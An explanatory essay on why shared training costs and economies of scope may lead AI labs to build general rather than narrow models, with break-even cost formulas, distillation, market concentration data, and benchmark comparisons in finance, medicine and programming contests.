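# Why commercial incentives could push an AI lab toward general rather than narrow AI, and what that does to takeoff

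## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how many jobs each system should do. Suppose a lab with a fixed budget wants to sell machine translation, help with writing software, and answers to medical questions. It can train a separate system for each job, with separate data, engineers and tests. Or it can spend most of the money training one model on all kinds of text, then adapt that model to all three jobs. The largest labs have taken the second approach, and some of them openly aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

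A common explanation for why AI labs pursue general systems is commercial. *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?*, an entry on AISafety.info, a website run by specialists and volunteers, gives a short version. Making a narrow system for every task would take a great deal of money and time, whereas one more general system covers a broad range of tasks, which is attractive both economically and strategically. The entry attaches two conditions. The lab needs an architecture (the basic design of the model) that is simple enough to scale up, such as the transformer, which the GPT models use. Making the model more general also must not reduce its ability on individual tasks too much or require too much extra computing power. The entry claims only that labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI seem to believe both conditions hold. A lab can spend heavily on a belief that later proves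 wrong, so the explanation could be right about why labs pursue general AI even if the labs are wrong about the economics.

The choice between general and narrow AI matters outside the labs because it may affect *takeoff*, the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI that transforms the economy or far exceeds human ability.

### Narrow and general

A narrow model does one task or a small family of tasks; AISafety.info's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives playing board games and recommending products as examples. A general model performs many unrelated tasks. Morris and colleagues, whose classification of AI systems is widely used, sort systems as narrow or general and then grade each against skilled adults. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, records the objection that generality comes in degrees.

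*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the two categories with five levels of generality for working systems. A system at the first level masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. Systems at the second level master a family of related tasks, those at the third several domains that require different mental abilities, those at the fourth most human cognitive domains, and those at the fifth all of them. The paper places AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at the first level and ChatGPT-3.5 at the third. The imaginary lab's translation system would be at the first or second level and its combined model at the third. The lab's immediate decision is therefore how general to make its next model, and that decision need not involve AGI.

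AGI is near the top of the scale of generality, though there is no agreed point at which it begins. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether the AI must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", limits the range to work that has a price. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires at least median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone pays for them. The difference matters for incentives because a lab whose system meets OpenAI's definition necessarily has something to offer in most lines of work.

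Being general may also involve more than being able to do many things. The forum essay *is generality just a bag of capabilities* compares a system with a thousand separate skills and no transfer between them to a system with a hundred skills, each of which it can extend to slightly unfamiliar problems. If the second system can use one new domain to reach the next, it has an ability the first lacks. A lab with three products to sell may need only a wide range of skills, but the ability to extend them matters more to a lab that cannot predict what customers will want, or that hopes its model will do original research.

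### How a lab makes and sells a general model

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term *foundation model* for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and other people build on it.

The expensive first stage is *pretraining*. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and often images or sound, and learns to predict parts of it, such as the next word. Nobody has to label the examples, because the right answers are already in the data, and the same method works on French prose, program code and medical textbooks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call such processing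 capacity *compute*.

*Adaptation* fits a pretrained model to a particular use. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples; Bengio and colleagues mention a large collection of radiological images. In prompting, developers describe the task in words and leave the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, unchanged. The imaginary lab might fine-tune its model on graded medical answers and on code that passes its tests, and find that translation needs only a prompt. Adaptation is cheaper than pretraining because it takes far less compute, but it can take a lot of human labour.

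After that the lab pays for *inference*, which means running the finished model to answer requests. This cost grows with every customer. Most business customers use the model through an application programming interface, or *API*. Their software sends a request to the lab's machines and gets an answer back, and the model stays under the lab's control. A retailer's customer-service chatbot may use another company's general model in this way. A lab can instead release an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but then it no longer controls who uses the model or what they pay.

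### Generality and agency

A general model need not be an agent. Agency here means pursuing goals over time by planning, acting, checking the results and continuing without a person directing each step. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a goal and tools such as memory, a web browser or control of a computer.

A system can be high in autonomy and low in generality, or the reverse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo above ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy because it chooses and plays its moves without human direction, although it can only play Go. ChatGPT-3.5 can translate, give advice and write code, but it relies on a person to start each task and check the output. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length argument against building AGI, adds intelligence as a separate property and argues that the danger is greatest in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

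The savings from shared training give labs a reason to build general models, but not to build agents. A lab can sell translation and medical answers without an agent. The reason to build agents is the hope of replacing whole workers, since most jobs involve more than answering questions. OpenAI's definition of AGI already includes the phrase "highly autonomous". Someone could accept the commercial case for general models and still think that labs should keep them from acting on their own.

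### Speed, smoothness and the number of projects

Arguments about takeoff often go wrong because people use one word for several properties. One of these is speed, meaning how long the takeoff lasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two ways to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, and calls a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely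 rapid by historical standards.

If a lab made large gains in-house and released nothing, takeoff would be under way by Bostrom's measure but not by Christiano's. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish takeoff from *diffusion*, the spread of existing capabilities through the economy.

A takeoff is smooth if capability rises in a series of modest steps and sharp if it rises in leaps. People often say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one, but a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time, as the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* explains. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to that work until near the end.

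Another question is whether one project leads by a wide margin or many advance together. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines what would change if Western governments and firms merged their efforts. The merger would alter the race with China and among Western developers, and it would concentrate power, because no other Western AGI project would remain as a check. The effect on security is less clear, because a single project would have fewer systems to guard but might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

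### The chain of premises

With these terms the commercial argument runs as follows.

1. A lab can share one training cost across many tasks.
2. A general model gives up little performance on each task compared with a narrow one.
3. Larger general models earn more.
4. One interface reaches many markets.
5. The gains that firms expect from AGI add to the pull.
6. Labs therefore build general models, and takeoff changes as a result.

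The premises depend on each other less than their numbering suggests. Cost-sharing is worthless if customers reject the general model as second-rate, so premises 1 and 2 support the conclusion only if both are true. But a firm with high enough hopes of AGI might build general models at a loss for years, even if premises 1 to 4 were all false.

The **shared cost** premise is that one general system costs less to develop, run and maintain than all the narrow systems it replaces. The usual case takes this for granted, as *is generality just a bag of capabilities* points out, but it may not hold. The imaginary lab could save on training and still lose money if its big model costs more per answer than three small ones and customers ask enough questions. However, *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes an asymmetry in which a general model is fairly easy to specialise, while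 broadening a narrow one usually means starting again from a more general design. A lab that is unsure of next year's market therefore has reason to pay extra for breadth.

Narrow systems may also become cheap to make. *ForgeSystem* (2026) describes AI agents that build a specialised artefact for a single demand if $B > C$. Here $B$ is the artefact's total benefit over whatever would otherwise have served that demand, for as long as the demand lasts, and $C$ is the full cost of building, checking and maintaining it. Better and cheaper AI labour lowers $C$. General models would then weaken the case for using general models everywhere, though somebody would still have to build the general model that makes the artefacts.

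**Little loss.** Goldfeder and colleagues think this premise is wrong as a general rule. Tasks can compete for a model's limited capacity, and training on one can change the parameters in ways that harm another, which is called *negative transfer*. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. The theorem seems the weaker objection because it covers all possible problems, while a lab cares only about the ones people pay to solve, which have a lot in common. Negative transfer is a practical problem, and how much it matters could vary by product. A lab may lose nothing if its translations are slightly worse, but it may lose the whole market if its medical answers are.

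**Larger models earn more.** This premise would fail if buyers stopped paying for improvement. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, data and training compute, and they don't predict revenue. Genewein and colleagues expect that at least the cognitive work today's AI can do will become a commodity, with standard products and interchangeable suppliers. Commodity sellers seldom earn much on each sale. But they also allow that a large share of useful work might require the biggest models, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders drive each other's spending up.

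An API delivers answers, but a hospital may also want regulatory approval, a link to its patient records and someone to hold liable. If every market needs its own version of that work, the lab will need a separate sales campaign for each, even though they all use the same interface. Other firms can do this work on top of the lab's model without paying to train it. They extend the lab's reach but may keep much of the profit.

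**Expected gains from AGI.** *Keep the Future Human* gives two reasons why AGI could be so profitable. A firm with a general product can try every sector at once. AGI could also replace workers one for one, and labour is a substantial part of costs in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. The incentive to build AGI would weaken if firms expected rivals to catch up so quickly that competition passed the gains on to customers, or if narrower tools could do most of the same work. The book also argues that companies want to control who can use such systems, which would mean that profit is not their only motive.

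AISafety.info's answer warns that a lab trying to build only narrow systems could, with enough time and computing power, end up with a more general one by training on a task that requires a broad model of the world. If generality comes with scale in this way, the commercial incentive to build large models is enough to explain why they are general.

The step from general AI to takeoff needs separate support. When three products use one model, an upgrade to that model improves all three at once, which could make progress lumpier. A flaw spreads the same way, since, as Bommasani and colleagues warn, every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation. High training costs could reduce the number of leading projects. Revenue could speed up progress by paying for the next, larger model, and a model that is good at coding might speed up the lab's own research. Any of these effects could fail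 to occur. Customers may adopt new abilities one task at a time, at their own pace, even if the abilities appear suddenly, and the many separate AI services that the researcher Eric Drexler envisages could make automation just as broad without a single general model behind them.

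## How one general model spreads its training cost over many tasks

Training one model for several products saves money only if it costs less than the separate training it replaces. A lab with three products might well lose money by sharing one model, because a model that handles translation, code and medicine probably costs far more to train than any one of three narrow models. A lab with three hundred products might save a great deal. The break-even point is somewhere in between.

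### The break-even number of tasks

Suppose a lab wants to serve *N* tasks. A separate narrow model costs *C* per task, so covering all of them costs *CN*. A general model costs *F* once, mostly for pretraining, plus *s* per task for adaptation. The general model is cheaper when

$$F + sN < CN$$

If adaptation costs less than building a narrow model, so that *C* − *s* is positive, this rearranges to

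$$N > \frac{F}{C - s}$$

Once the lab has the general model, it saves *C* − *s* on each task, and the formula gives the number of tasks it needs to recover *F*.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the general model costs $1 billion to train (*F*) and another $2 million for each task (*s*), while a separate model for each task costs $50 million (*C*). The general model saves $48 million per task after the initial training, so it is cheaper overall from 21 tasks upwards. At 20 tasks it costs $1.04 billion, compared with $1 billion for separate models, and at 100 tasks it costs $1.2 billion, compared with $5 billion.

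The figure for *F* is realistic. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an April 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a leading model cost about $100 million to train and models then in development about $1 billion. It also cites an academic estimate that these costs were growing about 2.4-fold a year. If *F* grew at that rate while *C* and *s* stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 21 tasks to about 50 after one year and 120 after two.

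*C* is harder to estimate because it depends on where the narrow model starts. The illustrative $50 million suits a model built from scratch with the team's own data. But *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper about models small enough to run on a consumer device, says that fine-tuning such a model takes only a few GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains these models). Starting from another company's open-weight model costs less because that company has already paid for pretraining. If the lab could make an adequate specialist this way for $5 million, the general model would save only $3 million per task and the threshold would rise to 334 tasks.

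The lab may not have to pay all of *s* either. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that a business customer usually has the data needed for fine-tuning. A healthcare provider can adapt a model with its own treatment records, which the lab would otherwise have to buy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, also assume that the firm building the application pays for adaptation. They cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, most of which Alibaba presumably did not pay for.

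Real tasks also differ in size. The general model pays for itself when its total savings across all tasks exceed *F*, so a few large markets might be enough. Once the lab has spent *F*, for whatever reason, that money no longer affects its next decision. A lab that built its model for programmers can add translation for $2 million, while a competitor starting from nothing pays $50 million. Labs may therefore expand into many markets without first calculating that 21 tasks would justify the original expense.

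### Running costs and replacement

A large general model usually costs more to run than a small specialised one. Let *d* be the extra inference cost of each request and *Q* the number of requests per task over the period that the lab is comparing. The saving on each task shrinks by *dQ*, and the condition becomes

$$N > \frac{F}{C - s - dQ}$$

With *d* at $0.001 and *Q* at 10 billion, the general model costs an extra $10 million per task to run, and the threshold rises from 21 tasks to 27. At 48 billion requests per task, the extra cost is $48 million, which cancels the whole saving, so the general model can't recover its training cost however many tasks it covers. Small specialised models are therefore cheaper for very high-volume uses.

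Some real systems far exceed that volume. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an advertising system that processes millions of candidate ads per second. At one million per second, it would process 48 billion ads in a little over thirteen hours.

Most business uses are much smaller. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compares models that extract structured information from contracts. A small specialised model on the user's own machines cost $0.018 per contract, against $0.149 to $0.456 for leading models through an API, which makes *d* roughly 13 to 44 cents. If a separate model still cost $48 million more to build than an adaptation, it would pay off only after about 110 million to 370 million contracts. The difference is surely much smaller for a contract model. If it were $1 million, the separate model would pay off after about 2.3 million to 7.6 million contracts, which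 a large legal-software company might reach.

The formula depends on sums of money, so cost ratios can mislead. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) compares specialised and general models that predict how students will answer questions. For 100,000 students with 40 predictions each, the specialised models cost less than $2 a year to run, and the general ones cost $1,230 to $24,741. The specialised models were up to 12,400 times cheaper, but they saved less than $25,000 a year. That saving would justify using a specialised model that already exists, or one that a small team can build quickly, but not an expensive new project.

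Comparisons with API prices also tend to overstate *d* for a lab, since the price may include a profit margin and overheads. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which found its small text-recognition model about 52 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6, acknowledges that its method can put commercial providers at a disadvantage. A lab deciding what to build should compare its own costs rather than the prices customers pay. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* comes closer to those costs by estimating that a model of 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one of 70 to 175 billion. It also considers the counter-argument that central hosting keeps large models cheap. A lab that serves many tasks from one pool of machines can keep them busy, whereas a specialist model with few users may leave its hardware idle for much of the day.

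So far *F* and *d* have been separate numbers, but a larger model raises both. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a firm that chooses how large a language model to train and on how much data. They measure data and output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use two standard approximations:

$$\text{training compute} = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

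$$\text{inference compute} = 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens processed}$$

Doubling both the parameters and the training data therefore quadruples training compute and doubles the compute for each token served. If compute were the only cost and the specialist cost almost nothing to run, *F* in the illustration would rise to $4 billion and *d* to about $0.002. At 10 billion requests per task, the threshold would rise from 27 tasks to 143.

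The larger model has to attract many new uses or sell at higher prices to make up for this. Hao and Merrill assume that each buyer needs some minimum quality, so a better model wins more buyers. Under their default assumption about how quickly those gains tail off, current spending on training exceeds the most profitable level even when data is plentiful. In their model, the spending is justified only if the gains hardly tail off as quality improves. They also assume the firm has a monopoly, and a lab with close rivals may find it harder to recover the money.

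The last adjustment is for replacement. Suppose the lab trains its general model *k* times, counting the first, during the life of one narrow model, and has to adapt it to every task each time. Leaving running costs aside, the condition is

$$N > \frac{kF}{C - ks}$$

When *k* is 4, the threshold is 96 tasks. Most of the increase comes from repeating the pretraining, since the threshold would still be 84 if the first round of adaptation carried over to later models at no cost. The true threshold may lie between 84 and 96. Xu and colleagues argue that a firm learns to adapt one family of models more cheaply with practice, which also gives it a reason to stay with the same supplier.

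This calculation favors narrow models because it assumes they never need retraining. If customers expect a better translator every year, the lab has to retrain the narrow translator too. When it retrains both kinds of model equally often, *k* cancels out and the threshold returns to 21. Frequent retraining therefore weakens the case for a general model only on tasks where an old narrow model remains good enough, as it might for sorting invoices.

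### An experiment with shared and separate training

In *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues at Apple (2024) measured quantities close to *F*, *C* and *s* on a very small scale. They wanted models of 126 million parameters for nine kinds of text, including legal documents, medical abstracts, film subtitles and parliamentary proceedings. They wrote the total cost as a shared training cost plus a specialisation cost multiplied by the number of tasks, the same form as *F* + *sN*.

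One of the researchers' methods trained a separate small model for each domain. They first sorted a large collection of web text into 1,024 clusters by content. They then trained each model on text drawn from the clusters in proportions that matched its domain, and fine-tuned it on a small sample from the domain itself. This training took up to 130 GPU-hours per domain, and none of it was shared between domains.

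The other method began with one large network of about 1.4 billion parameters, built so that the researchers could compute small models from it directly. Training the large network took up to 650 GPU-hours. Producing and fine-tuning a small model for a new domain then took about a minute with a million-token sample from that domain. The first formula puts the break-even point for these numbers at just over five domains. Running costs don't affect the result because both methods end with a small model of the same size. The estimate is rough because the researchers reported upper limits on training time and the two methods did not produce equally good models.

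Separate training produced better small models, measured by how well they predicted unseen text from their domain. When the domain sample was only a million tokens, these models even beat a general model six times their size. Separate training was therefore the better choice for a single task. Grangier and colleagues also compared the approaches for 7 and 50 tasks, and separate training became less attractive as the number grew, because its whole cost recurs with every task. A lab might reasonably pay for separate models if it had two or three very valuable products, but it would share training across fifty modest ones.

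The experiment supports the form of the cost model more than any particular threshold. The models tested were tiny by the standards of commercial labs, the researchers tried only one size of specialist, and predicting text well is only loosely related to doing paid work well.

### Distillation as reuse

Under the formula with running costs, separate training seemed better for high-volume uses, but *distillation* gives the lab another option. In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of a large model, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens were plausible according to the teacher.

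Suppose that distilling a student costs *t* per task, including the cost of running the teacher to generate training data. The total cost is then *F* + *tN*. The student runs as cheaply as any other small model, so *dQ* drops out and the threshold is *F*/(*C* − *t*). If *t* is $5 million, the lab breaks even at 23 tasks regardless of volume, even at the 48 billion requests where the large model itself could never break even.

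A distilled model is therefore one of the products of the shared investment, and its low running cost is part of the return on *F*. Anyone who calls it a cheaper alternative to the general model is leaving out the cost of training the teacher.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation did better if the teacher already existed or would serve many students, up to a compute limit that grew with the size of the student. A developer that needs only one student and has no teacher should train the small model directly. Grangier and colleagues similarly found that distillation improved their small models if they ignored the compute used for the teacher, but brought little benefit once they counted it.

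Distillation also has technical limits. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training does at least as well with enough data and compute, and that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student when the gap between them is too wide. A lab therefore cannot assume that its largest model is the best teacher for its smallest.

Meta uses this approach for the advertising system whose volume seemed to rule out a large model. Meta (2025) describes GEM, a large foundation model for choosing ads, which passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that do the high-volume work of serving users. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports a fourfold increase in GEM's training compute within twelve months. GEM covers many ad formats and goals, but it is fairly narrow compared with a chatbot and does not translate or write code. Sharing a model saves money only on tasks that benefit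 from the same training, so the savings can justify a model for a whole industry without justifying AGI.

Labs that sell general models also sell small ones. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, which is in early access, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to train the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google aims another model, Flash-Lite, at agents that carry out millions of simple tasks cheaply, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). A customer who finds the largest model too expensive may therefore switch to a smaller one from the same lab.

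The lab benefits less when an outsider distils its model. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) describes a small specialised model trained on data from several larger ones. At about 10,000 queries a day, it cost $8,400 a year to run, while sending the same queries to GPT-4o would have cost about $2.19 million. The small model still depended on the investment in the larger ones, but most of the saving went to its users. A distilled model can also take sales from the general model used to train it.

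Some specialized models can be trained without a general model. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, argue that once a business has specified a task precisely and can test the results, it can often replace the foundation model with something simpler, faster and easier to interpret. For example, an insurer could fit a statistical model to its own claims records, and that model would compete with the general model without depending on it. Benthall and Clark's argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how many tasks it covers. But a business may still need the general model while it works out what the task is. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* proposes recording an agent's calls to a large model and using the records to fine-tune small replacements, so the general model would do the work first and supply the data to train them.

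### Economies of scope and the number of labs

A firm has *economies of scale* when the average cost of a product falls as output grows, and *economies of scope* when making several products together costs less than making them separately. In the cost model, a lab spreads the fixed cost *F* through scale when it serves more translation requests, and through scope when the same model also answers medical questions. Only economies of scope give the lab a reason to make the model general.

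Vipra and Korinek find economies of both scale and scope in foundation models. They describe a high fixed cost of training, a much lower cost for each fine-tuned version and a low cost of operation. In their summary they mention "some" economies of scope, but in the main text they expect them to be very large. They may be defining the term differently in the two places, since the summary refers to one company making several foundation models and the main text to one model serving many industries. They argue for the second kind of saving, which is the one that matters here, from the cost structure and from examples, such as a model that both plans holidays and checks code, but they do not measure it.

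They predicted from the same costs that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than two. A second lab that trains a similar model pays *F* again for much the same result. They expected a small number of leading firms, with intense competition among less capable models.

About a year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) kept their analysis of costs and still expected very large economies of scope, but described fierce competition, "in stark contrast" to their earlier draft. Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra still thought the market could become more concentrated later.

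Data from the following two years mostly supports the revision. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. The index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so the fall is like going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from many labs. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually stayed in the lead for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. No model dominated every use. Programmers chose models close to the best available, while much less capable ones dominated translation and role-play.

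However, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that its OpenRouter data cover just under 1 per cent of all purchases of language-model inference, and OpenRouter's customers may switch more readily than most. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still described a consensus that the market for general-purpose AI was highly concentrated.

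Economies of scope can exist even when many labs compete. The cost model compares two ways for one lab to cover its tasks, and the general model can be cheaper for each of several labs. If five labs serve the same 100 tasks and divide the customers equally, each can still spread *F* over 100 tasks. Each also handles fewer requests per task, so the general model's higher running cost matters less. But competition can reduce the income needed to repay *F*, because a lab that charges little more than its running costs has almost nothing left for training.

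Cheap open-weight models could also reduce the number of tasks that earn the leading labs money. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which these models take over routine coding, drafting and similar work, at about a thousandth of the development cost. The leading labs would then have to recover their training costs from the minority of customers who need the best models, such as those doing new science or high-stakes regulated work. *N* would fall as *F* rose. By late 2025 this had happened only in part. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet handled less than 30 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter.

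## Where general models match specialised ones and where they do not

A lab that uses one model for many tasks may lose some performance on each, and the loss is hard to measure. A clean test would give two teams the same starting model and the same compute, have them put equal effort into prompts, and let only one team specialise its model. Few published comparisons come close to this. Most compare a specialised model with a general one that is also larger or newer, so a win for the general model may show only that being larger or newer outweighed the benefit of specialising.

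The unequal comparison can still be the right one for a buyer such as a bank, which has to choose among the models on sale. If the best general model is larger than any financial model because dozens of industries share its cost, its size is one of the benefits of being general.

### Finance and medicine

BloombergGPT was an early attempt at a large model for one industry. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained the 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4's scores with BloombergGPT's published scores and with the scores of small models that other researchers had trained for single tasks.

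| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Finding relations between entities in company filings | 46.9 | no score | 56.3 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

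The last row gives accuracy in per cent. The other rows give F1 scores out of 100. F1 penalises both false findings and missed ones.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task tested except finding names in text. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. If so, a financial model of the same size might have done even better, but no one was selling such a model.

The small models are more serious competition. The one that found names best used a statistical method much older than large language models and was trained on agreements very similar to those in the test. It scored 82.7, but the same kind of model trained on general text scored only 17.2. GPT-4 reached 56.7 with just twenty examples in its prompt. A bank that processes one standard type of agreement would have done better with the small model, while a bank whose documents kept changing might have preferred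 GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on questions that require arithmetic over several steps. On a separate set of single questions about financial reports, it answered 78 per cent correctly when told to reason step by step, compared with 69 per cent for the specialised model and 91 per cent for human experts.

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical material. They changed only GPT-4's prompt, not its parameters. For each exam question, their program found similar questions in a training set and showed them to GPT-4 with explanations that GPT-4 had written. The program then asked the exam question several times, with the answer options in different orders, and took the most common answer. GPT-4 achieved the best results at the time on all nine sets of medical questions.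 On one set, modelled on the US licensing exam, it made 27 per cent fewer errors than the best specialised model.

The two systems were built on different foundation models, so the result can't isolate the effect of Google's medical training. GPT-4 also had some specialised help, since the example questions in its prompts were medical. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that training on biomedical text gave a clear advantage with the first, much smaller foundation models.

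A year later, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) ran a cleaner test, comparing seven medical language models with the general models their developers had built them from. Each pair had the same design and size and differed only in the extra medical training. The researchers also searched for the best prompt for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of format and examples. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were significantly better in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2 per cent and tied in the rest. They looked better than they were when every model got the same prompt and no significance tests were run, which may explain why their developers had reported gains.

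Exam questions may be a poor substitute for clinical work, so an extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), added questions about real clinical notes and raised the number of medical language models to ten. On the notes, the medical models won 26.7 per cent of comparisons and lost 56.7 per cent. After both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the test tasks, the medical models led by an average of 1.6 per cent in accuracy on exam-style questions but showed no significant advantage on the notes.

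This is probably because the general models had already learned from much of the same material. Many of the medical developers used research articles from PubMed, a public database, and general developers may well have collected those too. The studies are therefore evidence against retraining on public text, but they provide little evidence about what a hospital could gain from its own records, which no general developer has.

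Medical images complicate this explanation. *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models with Domain-Invariant Multi-Modal Masked Reconstruction* (2026) reports that models trained on web images and text often transfer poorly to medicine, because scans look different from ordinary photographs and clinical reports have their own vocabulary. Yet the two medical image models that Jeong and colleagues tested also failed to beat their general counterparts consistently. Evidently, a general model can be weak in a field where the available specialised training does little to help.

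### Programming and mathematics contests

Contests make good tests because the problems are new and the scoring is objective. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two general models, o1 and its successor o3, with a specialised version of o1 called o1-ioi. OpenAI tuned o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

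OpenAI specialised o1 for competitive programming by training it further on hard programming problems and building a procedure for choosing its answers. The procedure generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, the extra training raised the model's rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and adding the procedure raised it to 2,214. o3, a later general model, reached 2,724 with no hand-built procedure. On problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the specialised system, o1-ioi, scored 213 out of 600 and o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

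OpenAI had trained o3 with far more compute and on more recent data than the specialised model, and o3 attempted the problems after the contest. The result shows that a later general model beat an earlier specialised one, but not that general models are better at programming. It is still uncomfortable for a company, because the advantage OpenAI's engineers had built by hand lasted less than half a year.

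The following year OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models in the contest instead of building a special one. The best of them had also just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. The company took the same approach to the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said the system solved eleven of the twelve problems on the first try and the last one on its ninth submission. The best human team solved eleven.

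In mathematics, Google DeepMind also moved from specialised systems to a general model. In 2024 it used two specialised systems on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, AlphaProof for formal proofs and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*). Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal (McKay, *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad*). In 2025 a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, reached gold-medal standard (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It scored 35 points and worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, whereas the earlier systems had needed the problems translated into formal language (Maginative, *Gemini with Deep Think achieves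 gold at International Math Olympiad*). Two months later, an advanced version of the same model reached gold-medal level at the ICPC finals (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*).

The problems change every year, so the seven extra points are only a rough measure of progress. DeepMind had also given this version of Gemini additional training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good worked solutions, so it was more specialised than the ordinary product. Preparing a general model this way is still a much smaller commitment than building a separate system that can only do geometry.

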